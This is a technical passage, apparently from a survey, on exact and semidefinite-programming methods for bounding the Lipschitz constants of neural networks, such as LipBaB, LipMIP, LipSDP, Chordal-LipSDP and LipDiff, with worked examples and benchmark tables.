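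2. Bound the region. In the product formula for the Jacobian, enter 1 for neurons that are on, 0 for neurons that are off, and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for undecided ones. Interval arithmetic then gives a range for each entry of the Jacobian. Replace each range by its largest absolute value, and take the norm of the resulting matrix. No Jacobian in the region has a larger norm.
3. Take the region with the highest bound and split it on an undecided neuron in the earliest layer that has one. All earlier layers are decided, so this neuron's input is a linear function of the network's input, and the boundary between on and off is a flat cut. A linear program checks whether each side contains any points, and the algorithm drops an empty side.
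4. Check whether the cut has decided other neurons too, and compute a new bound for each side.
5. If a region has no undecided neurons left, the network is linear there and the norm of its Jacobian is exact. The largest exact value so far is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. A region whose upper bound is below it cannot contain the maximum, so there is no need to split that region.
6. Stop when the highest upper bound equals the largest exact value.

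The regions always cover the whole box, so the highest upper bound among them is still certified if the search stops early. The ratio of this bound to the largest exact value found so far shows how loose it could be. If the box contains p linear pieces, the search creates at most 2p − 1 regions, and usually far fewer.

For Network B, both neurons start undecided. The slope is d₁ + d₂, with each state between 0 and 1, so the initial bound is 2, the same as the product bound. Splitting on the first neuron leaves two regions:

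- For x > 0, the first neuron is on. The second receives −x, which is negative, so it is off. The slope is 1.
- For x < 0, the first neuron is off. The second receives a positive number, so it is on. The slope is again 1.

The search rules out the pattern with both neurons on because it would require x > 0 and −x > 0. It also rules out the pattern with both off because x would have to be negative and positive at once. No undecided neurons remain, and the search returns the true constant, 1.

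The inequalities must be strict because a program that checked x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0 would accept x = 0, admit the pattern with both neurons on, and return 2. Bhowmick and colleagues note that their linear solver has a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and may, in very rare cases, accept an impossible pattern. The result could then be too large, but it would still be a valid upper bound. Network B is sensitive to such errors because any positive bias on its neurons, however small, raises the true constant to 2.

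LipBaB works for the Euclidean norm, the maximum norm and the norm that sums absolute changes. The largest network in the tests of Bhowmick and colleagues had ten inputs, three hidden layers of 30 neurons and three outputs, and each input ranged from 0 to 0.1. In the Euclidean norm, the initial bound after 0.2 seconds was 139.8, about seven times the exact value of 19.5. The bound fell to 30.7 after 19 seconds, and the search reached the exact value after 79 seconds.

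### Mixed-integer programming

LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and some of its unknowns must be whole numbers. LipMIP gives each ReLU an unknown a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose the neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The state and the input then have to agree:

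l · (1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u · a

This forces z to be at least 0 when a is 1 and at most 0 when a is 0.

The program must also compute the gradient, which means working backwards through the network and multiplying by each neuron's state. A product w = a · y of two unknowns is not linear. But if y lies between l′ ≤ 0 and u′ ≥ 0, linear inequalities can express the product exactly:

l′ · a ≤ w ≤ u′ · a

y − u′ · (1 − a) ≤ w ≤ y − l′ · (1 − a)

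The first line forces w to be 0 when a = 0, and the second forces w to equal y when a = 1. Similar inequalities can express absolute values and maxima, so LipMIP can handle the maximum norm and the norm that sums absolute changes. The Euclidean norm involves squares, which inequalities of this kind can't express. The input region must also be bounded, because the inequalities need finite values for l and u.

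The solver can start by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program whose solution is an upper bound. The solver then branches by fixing individual values of a to 0 or 1. If it stops early, it still has a valid upper bound.

When z is exactly 0, the inequalities allow both states. For Network B, LipMIP could therefore set x = 0, turn both neurons on and return 2. Jordan and Dimakis exclude such cases by assuming the network is in general position. For a network with one input, this means no two neurons switch at the same point. They proved that almost every choice of weights and biases satisfies the assumption.

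They tested LipMIP on networks with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to distinguish ones from sevens in MNIST. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and the norm was the maximum norm. LipMIP took 69 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds. A second test used networks with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons, trained on synthetic data, and let every input range from 0 to 1. The exact values show how far off other methods were:

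| Method | Error on MNIST | Error on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient in a random sample | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | −37% | +28% |
| Linear program without branching | +39% | +362% |
| Product bound, converted to the maximum norm | +213% | +997% |

CLEVER's estimates were too low on one set of networks and too high on the other, so no fixed correction would have worked for both. The linear program took less than a quarter of a second in both tests but was far less accurate on the synthetic networks, probably because the region tested was the whole unit cube, which would leave the on/off state of many more neurons undetermined.

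### Where exact solvers stop finishing

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends LipBaB to every continuous piecewise linear activation function. One example is MaxMin, which sorts neurons in pairs and is popular in networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. Splitting on a MaxMin pair produces one region for each order of its two neurons.

ExLipBaB also computes the Jacobian at sampled points before the search to get a better initial lower bound. In a test on a small ReLU network, this greatly reduced the number of regions in memory but not the number of steps. This is expected, because the search always takes the region with the highest upper bound and would not have reached the discarded regions anyway.

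Splittgerber trained networks on three public datasets and computed their global Euclidean constants on a desktop computer. These runs finished:

| Dataset | Layer sizes | Activation | Product bound | LipSDP | Exact constant | Time for exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 358 s |
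| Wine quality | 11, 12, 12, 1 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine quality | 11, 12, 12, 1 | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 2 s |
| Wine quality | 11, 24, 24, 1 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 377 s |
| Bike sharing | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | ReLU | 30,848 | no valid bound | 10,802 | 10.9 h |

LipSDP, the semidefinite program of Fazlyab and colleagues, gave a bound within 0.1% of the exact constant for the abalone ReLU network and within 11% for all three wine networks in the table. Splittgerber used a later extension of LipSDP for the abalone MaxMin network, and its bound was almost twice the exact value.

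The LipSDP variant that Splittgerber describes as the most accurate returned 1.30 for the small wine ReLU network and 5,895 for the bike-sharing network. Both values are below the exact constants, so neither is an upper bound. The table uses a different variant for the wine network, but the other variants did not converge on the bike-sharing network.

Two runs never finished. The wine ReLU network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons was still running after 12 hours, and the bike-sharing MaxMin network after 24 hours. The number of patterns helps explain the jump from 37 seconds to more than 12 hours on the wine data. With 11 inputs and generic weights, a first layer of 12 ReLU neurons has 4,095 patterns and one of 24 has about 7 million, and the second layer multiplies both numbers. A MaxMin layer of 24 neurons has only 12 pairs to order, which may be why the MaxMin version of the wine network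 finished in about six minutes. But size is a poor predictor of running time. On the abalone data, MaxMin took 17 times as long as ReLU, and Splittgerber concludes that the complexity of the dataset matters even more than the size of the network.

Restricting the inputs makes the search much faster. For the wine MaxMin network with layers of 24 neurons, Splittgerber let every input range from −r to r:

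| r | Exact local constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 5 s |
| 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |

In these experiments, exact global computation became impractical at around 45 to 50 hidden neurons, while local computation handled networks with 60 to 90 in about a minute. Even the small MNIST network that Kuang and colleagues used to test rescaling has 200 hidden neurons. Splittgerber suggests running the branch-and-bound search in parallel, but expects that it will not scale beyond the smallest convolutional networks unless it exploits their structure. For larger networks, branch and bound is mainly useful for tightening local bounds from faster methods, and is stopped before it finishes.

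## LipSDP: one semidefinite program for the whole network

Exact search stops being practical at around 50 hidden neurons because there are too many activation patterns. LipSDP, the semidefinite program that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids enumerating these patterns by describing each neuron with a quadratic inequality. It then finds the smallest Lipschitz bound that follows from a weighted sum of these inequalities. Syed and Hu call its bounds the least conservative ones computable with a polynomial-time guarantee for activations with slopes between 0 and 1.

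### From a slope limit to a matrix

Suppose the network receives two different inputs. For one hidden neuron, let z be the difference between the two numbers it receives and a the difference between the two numbers it puts out. If the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1, then a = s·z for some s between 0 and 1. The product s(1 − s) is never negative, and multiplying it by z² gives

a · (z − a) ≥ 0

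This inequality holds exactly when a lies between 0 and z, so it is equivalent to the slope limit. For slopes between α and β, the inequality becomes (a − αz)(βz − a) ≥ 0. For example, a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero has α = 0.01 and β = 1.

The Lipschitz bound is also a quadratic inequality. If Δx is the change in the input and Δf the change in the output, a bound of √ρ means that ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖². To prove it, LipSDP gives each neuron i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and requires that

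‖Δf‖² + Σ 2λᵢ · aᵢ(zᵢ − aᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for every Δx and every set of numbers aᵢ, including values that the neurons could never produce. In the actual network each term of the sum is at least zero, so dropping the sum leaves ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖². The factor 2 only makes the matrices neater. Control theorists call this step the S-procedure.

For a network with one hidden layer, the vector of all zᵢ is W₁Δx and the output change Δf is W₂a. Let T be the diagonal matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal. Moving everything to the right-hand side gives a quadratic expression in Δx and a, with these coefficients:

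| | Δx | a |
|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | ρI | −W₁ᵀT |
| **a** | −TW₁ | 2T − W₂ᵀW₂ |

The requirement holds if and only if this matrix has no negative eigenvalue. The weights are known, and the unknowns ρ and T appear linearly in the matrix, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program. The biases cancel because each zᵢ is the difference of two numbers that contain the same bias.

### Networks A and B by hand

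In both of the small example networks, the first neuron receives x and the second receives −x. Their inequalities are therefore a₁(Δx − a₁) ≥ 0 and a₂(−Δx − a₂) ≥ 0. If both multipliers equal t, and s = a₁ + a₂ and d = a₁ − a₂, the weighted sum is

2tΔx·d − ts² − td²

Network A adds its two neurons, so its output changes by s. The left-hand side of the requirement is then

s² + 2tΔx·d − ts² − td² = (1 − t)s² + tΔx² − t(d − Δx)²

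If t is below 1, this grows without limit as s grows, so no ρ is large enough. If t is at least 1, the largest value is tΔx², so ρ = t. The best choice is t = 1, which gives L = 1, the true constant and half the product bound.

Network B subtracts its neurons, so its output changes by d, and the left-hand side is

−ts² − (t − 1)d² + 2tΔx·d

For t above 1, the maximum is at s = 0 and d = tΔx/(t − 1), and it gives ρ = t²/(t − 1).

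| t | ρ | Bound on L |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.12 |

The smallest bound is 2, at t = 2, although the true constant is 1. The worst case at t = 2 is a₁ = Δx and a₂ = −Δx, where both neurons are on and pass on the whole change, but no input turns both on. Unequal multipliers would not lower the bound, because every combination of on and off satisfies all the slope inequalities. LipSDP can therefore never return less than the formal constant, which is 2 for Network B.

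### What is lost by adding the inequalities

LipSDP can also exceed the formal constant. One example is a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons, whose output is the sum of the three ReLUs. The neurons' weight vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart. The sum of any two also has length 1, and all three sum to zero, so the formal and true constants are both 1.

Because the three neurons are interchangeable, equal multipliers are the best choice. The matrix condition then requires t ≥ 3/2 and ρ ≥ 3t/4, so the smallest ρ is 9/8 and the bound is 1.061.

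The extra 6% comes from requiring only the sum of the slope inequalities to hold. Suppose the input moves a distance of 1 along the first weight vector. The inputs to the three neurons then change by 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The summed inequality permits output changes of 0.854, 0.104 and 0.104, which add up to 1.061. ReLUs can't produce these changes, because the second and third neurons' outputs would rise as their inputs fall. These two neurons each contribute −0.0625 to the sum, but the first contributes +0.125, which cancels both violations.

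For one hidden layer and one output, the theorem of Wang and colleagues limits this kind of loss to about 25%.

### Many layers

In a deeper network, each hidden layer k has its own vector of output changes a_k and its own diagonal matrix of multipliers T_k. The layer receives the change W_k a_(k−1), so its slope inequalities involve only a_k and a_(k−1). For a network with three hidden layers and four weight matrices, the matrix is:

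| | Δx | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | ρI | −W₁ᵀT₁ | 0 | 0 |
| **a₁** | −T₁W₁ | 2T₁ | −W₂ᵀT₂ | 0 |
| **a₂** | 0 | −T₂W₂ | 2T₂ | −W₃ᵀT₃ |
| **a₃** | 0 | 0 | −T₃W₃ | 2T₃ − W₄ᵀW₄ |

Such a matrix is called block-tridiagonal, because only the diagonal blocks and their immediate neighbours are non-zero. Faster solvers exploit the zero blocks, and ECLipsE uses the same structure to choose the multipliers one layer at a time.

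LipSDP's bound is never larger than the product bound. For any layer,

‖z‖² − ‖a‖² = 2a·(z − a) + ‖z − a‖²

The right-hand side is a sum of slope inequalities plus a square, so LipSDP can derive ‖a‖ ≤ ‖z‖ from the slope inequalities. The product bound uses only this fact and the spectral norms. In the earlier dead-neuron example, the formal constant and the product bound are both 1,000,000, so LipSDP also returns 1,000,000.

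Users can adapt the program to bound quantities other than the overall constant. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) applies it to a network that predicts power flows in an electricity grid. The paper bounds the network's response to changes in particular input directions by replacing the first weight matrix W₁ with W₁U, where the matrix U contains those directions.

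### How close the bounds come

Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers and accuracies above 97%. Its bounds were tighter than those of CPLip, the average over matrix products described earlier, and those of SeqLip, a heuristic by Scaman and Virmaux that can underestimate the constant.

They concluded that the bounds nearly coincide with the true constants, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They compared the bounds with the norm of the product of all weight matrices, ‖W_K···W₁‖, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. This is the norm of the Jacobian with every neuron on, and it can exceed the true constant if no input turns every neuron on. For Network B, this norm is 2. The experiment therefore shows that LipSDP came close to the formal constant, but not necessarily to the true one.

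Splittgerber's comparison with exact constants is better evidence, though only for small networks. LipSDP's bound was 0.1% too high on one ReLU network and 6% too high on another. These percentages include the error from unreachable activation patterns as well as from the relaxation.

Fazlyab and colleagues also used LipSDP to compare training methods. MNIST classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples had smaller upper bounds than those trained in the standard way, and strengthening this robust training reduced both the bounds and the test accuracy. Networks with leaky ReLUs had larger upper bounds than networks of the same shape with ordinary ReLUs. Because these comparisons use upper bounds, they suggest but do not prove that the true constants differ.

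### One multiplier per neuron or per layer

The version described so far, LipSDP-Neuron, uses one multiplier for each neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one for each layer, which gives the solver fewer unknowns but makes the result depend on how the neurons are scaled.

The earlier network that computes 20·ReLU(x), with incoming weights of 10 and 1 and outgoing weights of 1 and 10, shows that the effect can be large. With one shared multiplier t, the smallest ρ is 3,660.25, at t = 60.5, so LipSDP-Layer returns √ρ = 60.5, the same bound as LipLT. LipSDP-Neuron allows a separate multiplier for each neuron, and multipliers of 2 and 200 give ρ = 400 and the exact constant of 20.

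Rescaling a neuron by a factor c scales its best multiplier by 1/c² and leaves the bound unchanged. LipSDP-Neuron therefore finds good scales automatically, a difference from LipSDP-Layer that Kuang and colleagues point out. A user of LipSDP-Layer can recover some of the lost tightness by rescaling the network first.

### The version that gives invalid bounds

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed a third version, LipSDP-Network, which they presented as the most accurate. It adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons, on the grounds that all neurons use the same activation function, so the number of unknowns grows like n² for n neurons. In their test on a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, the running time grew quadratically with the number of coupled neurons.

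LipSDP-Network is not a valid method. Patricia Pauli and colleagues published a counterexample in 2021, in *Training Robust Neural Networks Using Lipschitz Bounds*. The error is in the inequality for pairs. For two neurons i and j it requires

(aᵢ − aⱼ) · ((zᵢ − zⱼ) − (aᵢ − aⱼ)) ≥ 0

Suppose the inputs to both neurons increase by 1, but neuron i is on and neuron j is far below its threshold. Then zᵢ = zⱼ = 1, aᵢ = 1 and aⱼ = 0, and the left-hand side is −1. Two neurons with the same activation function can respond differently to the same change because they start from different points on its curve. The original proof does not account for this. It describes each neuron's response by a shifted copy of the activation function, but then applies a lemma that requires all the copies to be identical.

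The mistake can have drastic consequences. The function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both neurons always receive the same change, so zᵢ − zⱼ = 0 and the inequality for the pair becomes −(aᵢ − aⱼ)² ≥ 0. This forces the two output changes to be equal, which would make f constant. LipSDP-Network accordingly returns a bound of 0. LipSDP-Neuron returns 1, which is correct.

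This error probably explains why the version Splittgerber calls the most accurate returned a value below the exact constant for a wine-quality network. Later formulations of LipSDP, such as the one in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, allow only diagonal T.

There are valid ways to couple neurons. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives all the quadratic inequalities that hold for the changes in a layer of ReLUs, and suggests that they could give tighter bounds than LipSDP. The inequalities take the form of copositivity conditions, which require a quadratic expression to be non-negative only when all its variables are non-negative, and which are hard to check exactly for large matrices. The inequalities also involve only changes, and the biases cancel when changes are computed, so they can't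 bring the bound for Network B below 2.

### Splitting a deep network into pieces

Multiplying the bounds of separate blocks makes LipSDP usable on deep networks. The blocks share no weights, so a computer can process them in parallel. Fazlyab and colleagues measured these times on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory:

| Network | Blocks | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 1 | 5 s | 3 s |
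| 1 hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 1 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 1 hidden layer of 2,000 neurons | 1 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 1 hidden layer of 3,000 neurons | 1 | 735 s | 473 s |
| 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 1 | 20 s | 3 s |
| 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 20 | 136 s | 40 s |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 100 | 708 s | 216 s |

The deepest network has 50,000 hidden neurons, yet it took slightly less time than a single layer of 3,000. With blocks of fixed size, the time grows roughly in proportion to depth. It grows much faster with width. Doubling a single layer from 1,000 to 2,000 neurons multiplied the time for LipSDP-Neuron by about seven, and doubling it from 1,500 to 3,000 multiplied the time by nine. If the time keeps growing with the cube of the width, a layer of 30,000 neurons would take more than a week. Splitting does not help with a single wide layer, since cutting a network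 with one hidden layer leaves only the product bound.

LipSDP-Layer cut running time by about 70% on the deepest network but by only about a third on the widest. It reduces the number of multipliers but not the size of the matrix.

How much a cut loosens the bound depends on how the blocks on either side interact. Suppose a ReLU layer sits between the two diagonal matrices from the earlier example, the first with entries 10 and 0.1 and the second with entries 0.1 and 10. The network computes the ReLU of each input separately, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, and LipSDP-Neuron returns 1 for the whole network. Cutting the network in the middle gives a bound of 10 for each half, and so a bound of 100 for the whole network.

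Even so, splitting can give a far tighter bound than the product bound. Fazlyab and colleagues split a 100-layer network with random weights into blocks of six layers and got a bound more than 10²⁰ times smaller, a factor Kuang and colleagues cite as evidence of how loose the product bound is. Over 100 layers, that is only a factor of about 1.6 per layer. Modest savings within each block therefore multiply into a very large improvement in a deep network, but the resulting bound can still be too loose to certify anything.

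### The cost of ignoring the biases

Kuang and colleagues object that a method without access to the biases must give a bound that holds even for the worst possible ones. Their theorems cover ReLU and tanh and compare the true constant with the product bound. They extend the conclusion to semidefinite programs in a remark.

A direct calculation supports the remark. Their ReLU example with 100 neurons has a true constant of 50 when the biases alternate and 0 when they are equal. LipSDP returns 50 in both cases, which is half the product bound and exact when the biases alternate.

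The tanh example consists of m pairs of neurons and computes

m · (tanh(x) − tanh(x + b))

where b is a bias. LipSDP returns m for every b. The true constant is 0 at b = 0, where each pair cancels, and at least 0.58m at b = 1. Kuang and colleagues argue that losses of this kind can occur in every layer, so that the total grows exponentially with depth.

These examples show how bad the problem can get, but they may not be typical, because they depend on neurons that cancel almost perfectly. Splittgerber's two trained ReLU networks show nothing like this. However, those networks have only two hidden layers, and nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep, wide network to check whether the loss builds up.

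One way to bring the biases back into the estimate is to restrict the inputs to a known region. A program can then compute a range for the number each neuron receives, and this range depends on the biases. A ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 if its input stays positive over that range, and 0 if it stays negative. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) obtains narrower slope limits by passing the input bounds through the network. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* also narrows the limits, and solves an optimisation problem to find the largest value each neuron can receive.

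For example, the shifted version of Network B computes ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x). When x is between 2 and 8, the first neuron's input is between 3 and 9, so it is always on, and the second neuron's input is between −7 and −1, so it is always off. With their slopes fixed at 1 and 0, LipSDP returns the correct local constant of 1 instead of 2.

Computing a separate range for each neuron does not always tighten the bound. In the original Network B with inputs between −1 and 1, each neuron can be on or off, so both keep the full slope interval from 0 to 1. The bound remains 2 because the separate ranges don't capture the fact that the two neurons are never on together. Splitting the input region at x = 0 and solving one program for each half would give a bound of 1, but the number of such splits can grow exponentially in a large network.

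In October 2026, Felix Biertümpfel, Bin Hu and Peter Seiler published a different response, *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation*. According to Kuang and colleagues, it wraps an exponential-time algorithm around a semidefinite program to reduce some of the weaknesses they describe, which include dead neurons and biases.

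## Solving the same program faster: sparsity and first-order methods

Cutting a network into blocks makes LipSDP faster but loosens the bound. Chordal-LipSDP and LipDiff keep the whole program and its optimum, and change only the method of solving it.

The standard tool for a semidefinite program is an interior-point solver. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) identifies the amount of computation such solvers need for a large constraint matrix as the main disadvantage of SDP-based estimation. An interior-point solver usually needs only a few dozen steps, but each step computes how every unknown interacts with every other. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) gives the work as on the order of A³ + A²B² for a matrix with A rows and B unknowns. In LipSDP, A and B are both close to the number of neurons, so doubling the depth should multiply the work by about 16. The measured increase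 in *ECLipsE* was smaller. With 100 neurons per layer, going from 10 to 20 layers raised the time for LipSDP-Neuron from 89 to 789 seconds, a factor of about nine.

### The graph behind the matrix

Most entries in LipSDP's matrix are zero for a deep network, because each slope inequality links only neighbouring layers. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues use these zeros to replace the large matrix constraint with several small ones in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

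They describe the zeros with a graph. It has one vertex for each row of the matrix, which means one for each input and each hidden neuron. An edge joins two vertices if the matrix may have a non-zero entry where the row of one meets the column of the other. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other, and here every pair of neighbouring layers forms one. For a network with three hidden layers, the cliques cover these blocks:

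| | Δx | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **a₁** | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **a₂** | 0 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| **a₃** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each number from 1 to 3 labels a clique, and 0 marks a block of zeros. With two inputs and two neurons per layer, the matrix is 8 by 8, and three overlapping 4-by-4 blocks cover every nonzero entry.

A graph is chordal if every ring of four or more vertices has a chord, an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the ring. By a known theorem, a matrix with a chordal graph has no negative eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of matrices, one per clique, that each have no negative eigenvalue and are zero outside their clique.

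One half of the theorem is obvious, since a sum of non-negative quadratic expressions is non-negative. The other half says that a split always exists. Take a chain with one input and two hidden neurons, one after the other, and all weights equal to 1. The Lipschitz constant is 1, and LipSDP proves it with both multipliers equal to 1. The matrix then stands for

Δx² − 2Δx·a₁ + 2a₁² − 2a₁a₂ + a₂² = (Δx − a₁)² + (a₁ − a₂)²

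The first square involves only Δx and a₁, and the second only a₁ and a₂. The coefficient 2 of a₁² must split into 1 and 1, because any other split would make one of the two parts negative for some values. In larger networks, completing the square in Δx gives a part that involves only Δx and a₁, and leaves a smaller matrix of the same layered form.

Without chords, the split can fail. Suppose four vertices form a ring, the entries along its edges are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and every diagonal entry is 1.5. This matrix has no negative eigenvalue (the smallest is about 0.09). But each edge would need a 2-by-2 matrix whose diagonal entries add up to at least 2, so the four edges need at least 8 in total, and the diagonal entries add up to only 6. Two inputs and two first-layer ReLUs form such a ring, because the entries between neurons of the same layer are zero. Xue and colleagues add the missing chords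 by treating all entries within a layer as possibly non-zero. For a leaky ReLU, those entries are in fact non-zero.

### What the split saves

Chordal-LipSDP uses the same multipliers as LipSDP, adds one small matrix for each clique, and requires the small matrices to add up to the large one. Xue and colleagues proved that it has the same optimum as LipSDP, so the split loses no accuracy.

The savings grow with depth. For a network with 2 inputs and 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons, the LipSDP matrix has 2,452 rows and about 6 million entries, while the clique matrices in Chordal-LipSDP have at most 100 rows each and about 480,000 entries in all. A network with a single hidden layer has only one clique, the whole matrix, so Chordal-LipSDP saves nothing. Widening the layers enlarges every clique.

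Xue and colleagues timed both programs on 50 networks with random weights, 5 to 50 layers deep and 10 to 50 neurons wide, using the same commercial interior-point solver on a 28-core machine with 125 GB of memory. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster on deep networks, especially beyond about 20 layers. At 10 layers or fewer it was not necessarily faster, probably because it takes extra time to set up many small constraints and the equation that links them. The product bound took less than 0.1 seconds on every network.

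Memory is still a limit. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* tests a later chordal method on a related program that bounds how strongly a feedback loop containing a neural network amplifies disturbances. With 50 neurons per layer, the chordal method and the undivided program gave identical bounds at 20, 40 and 60 layers, but both ran out of memory at 80 layers on a 16 GB laptop.

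Chordal-LipSDP also has a tuning parameter τ, which couples each neuron with the next τ neurons and was meant to tighten the bound. The bound is valid only for τ = 0, because the coupling uses the same false inequality for pairs of neurons as LipSDP-Network. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this in a revised version of their paper. In their experiments, the estimate fell by at least a factor of ten as τ increased, but the estimates for τ > 0 are not certified bounds.

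For some activations, the constraint separates into one condition per layer. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends LipSDP to activations such as MaxMin. In a feedforward network, its condition for layer k is that T_(k−1) − W_kᵀT_kW_k has no negative eigenvalue, where T_k now has small blocks for the groups of neurons sorted together. The matrix in each condition is only as large as one layer, and neighbouring conditions share only the multipliers.

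### Turning the constraint into a penalty

LipDiff does not use an interior-point solver. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs for Lipschitz Constant*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) replace the matrix constraint with a penalty that grows with the amount of violation. They call the new program EP-LipSDP, for "exact penalty", and their implementation LipDiff.

For a network with one hidden layer and one output, let ℓ be a candidate for the Lipschitz constant. As before, T holds the multipliers, and γ is one more non-negative unknown. The main part of their matrix C is

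| | 1 | Δx | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | γ − 2ℓ | 0 | W₂ |
| **Δx** | 0 | −γI | W₁ᵀT |
| **a** | W₂ᵀ | TW₁ | −2T |

The signs are the reverse of those in the earlier LipSDP matrix, so the constraint is now that C has no positive eigenvalue. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of C, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. EP-LipSDP minimises

ℓ + ½Rλ

where R is a fixed number. If R is too small, the minimum may lie at a point that violates the constraint and gives too small a value. Finding a sufficient R was the main theoretical difficulty.

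To see which R works, take two inputs at most 1 apart and let u be the vector (1, Δx, a). Then

uᵀCu = 2(Δf − ℓ) + γ(1 − ‖Δx‖²) + 2 Σ tᵢaᵢ(zᵢ − aᵢ)

In the actual network the last two terms are never negative, so 2(Δf − ℓ) is at most uᵀCu, which is at most λ‖u‖². The length of u is also limited. Neuron i's output changes by no more than its input does, and its input changes by at most the length of its weight vector wᵢ. Therefore ‖u‖² is at most

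R = 2 + Σ‖wᵢ‖²

and Δf is at most ℓ + ½Rλ. For inputs further apart, one can add up the changes over shorter steps.

This argument holds for every choice of the non-negative unknowns, so the objective value is a certified bound at every step of the optimisation. Stopping early still gives a valid bound, though it may be loose. The full program also has a multiplier for each neuron's limit ‖wᵢ‖, and Wang, Hu and colleagues proved that the program's minimum equals LipSDP's bound.

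The function ReLU(x), with both weights equal to 1, shows how the penalty corrects a candidate that is too low. Here R = 3 and the true constant is 1. With t = γ = 1 and ℓ = 1, the largest eigenvalue is 0 and the bound is exactly 1. Lowering ℓ to 0.9 raises the largest eigenvalue to 0.074, so the bound becomes 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.074, or about 1.01.

### Why first-order steps need less memory

Without the matrix constraint, the unknowns only have to stay non-negative. LipDiff can therefore use a first-order method, which needs only the slope of the objective and moves the unknowns a short way downhill at each step. PyTorch can compute the slope automatically, using the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue. Where two eigenvalues tie for the largest, the objective has a kink, so the method uses a subgradient, a substitute for the slope that is defined even at kinks.

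Wang, Hu and colleagues find the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm, which uses C only to multiply vectors. A program can compute these products from the weights without storing C. A network with 784 inputs, ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and ten outputs has about 9.8 million weights, while its full LipSDP matrix has 116 million entries. An interior-point solver also has to store and factorise large matrices that describe how the unknowns interact.

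However, subgradient methods can need many steps. In the worst case, halving the error takes about four times as many. The Lanczos algorithm approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, as power iteration does with the spectral norm, and the objective multiplies any shortfall by ½R. Certifying the result therefore requires computing the final eigenvalue accurately or adding a margin for the error.

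Wang, Hu and colleagues ran LipDiff on networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They say that chordal methods cannot handle practical networks for either dataset. They also describe a starting point at which the objective equals the product bound. Syed and Hu's formula for such a point, in the notation of the earlier LipSDP matrix, gives every neuron in layer k the same multiplier, the square of the product of the norms of all later weight matrices. Apart from rounding errors, a run that starts there and keeps the lowest value found can't end above the product bound.

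### A test in which LipDiff did far worse than the product bound

In 2024, Xu and Sivaranjani compared LipDiff with their own method, ECLipsE, and found that LipDiff's bounds were far above the product bound. Their test networks had four inputs, one output and random weights, with each weight matrix scaled to a norm drawn at random between 0.4 and 1.8. LipDiff ran on two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, while the other methods ran on a laptop, so the running times are not directly comparable.

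| Layers | Neurons per layer | Product bound | LipDiff, normalised | LipSDP-Neuron, normalised | LipDiff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.023 | 1.72 | 0.76 | 22 s |
| 30 | 80 | 0.010 | 155.9 | over 15 min | 51 s |
| 50 | 80 | 0.057 | 5.32 | over 15 min | 178 s |
| 75 | 80 | 1.291 | 18.6 | over 15 min | 532 s |
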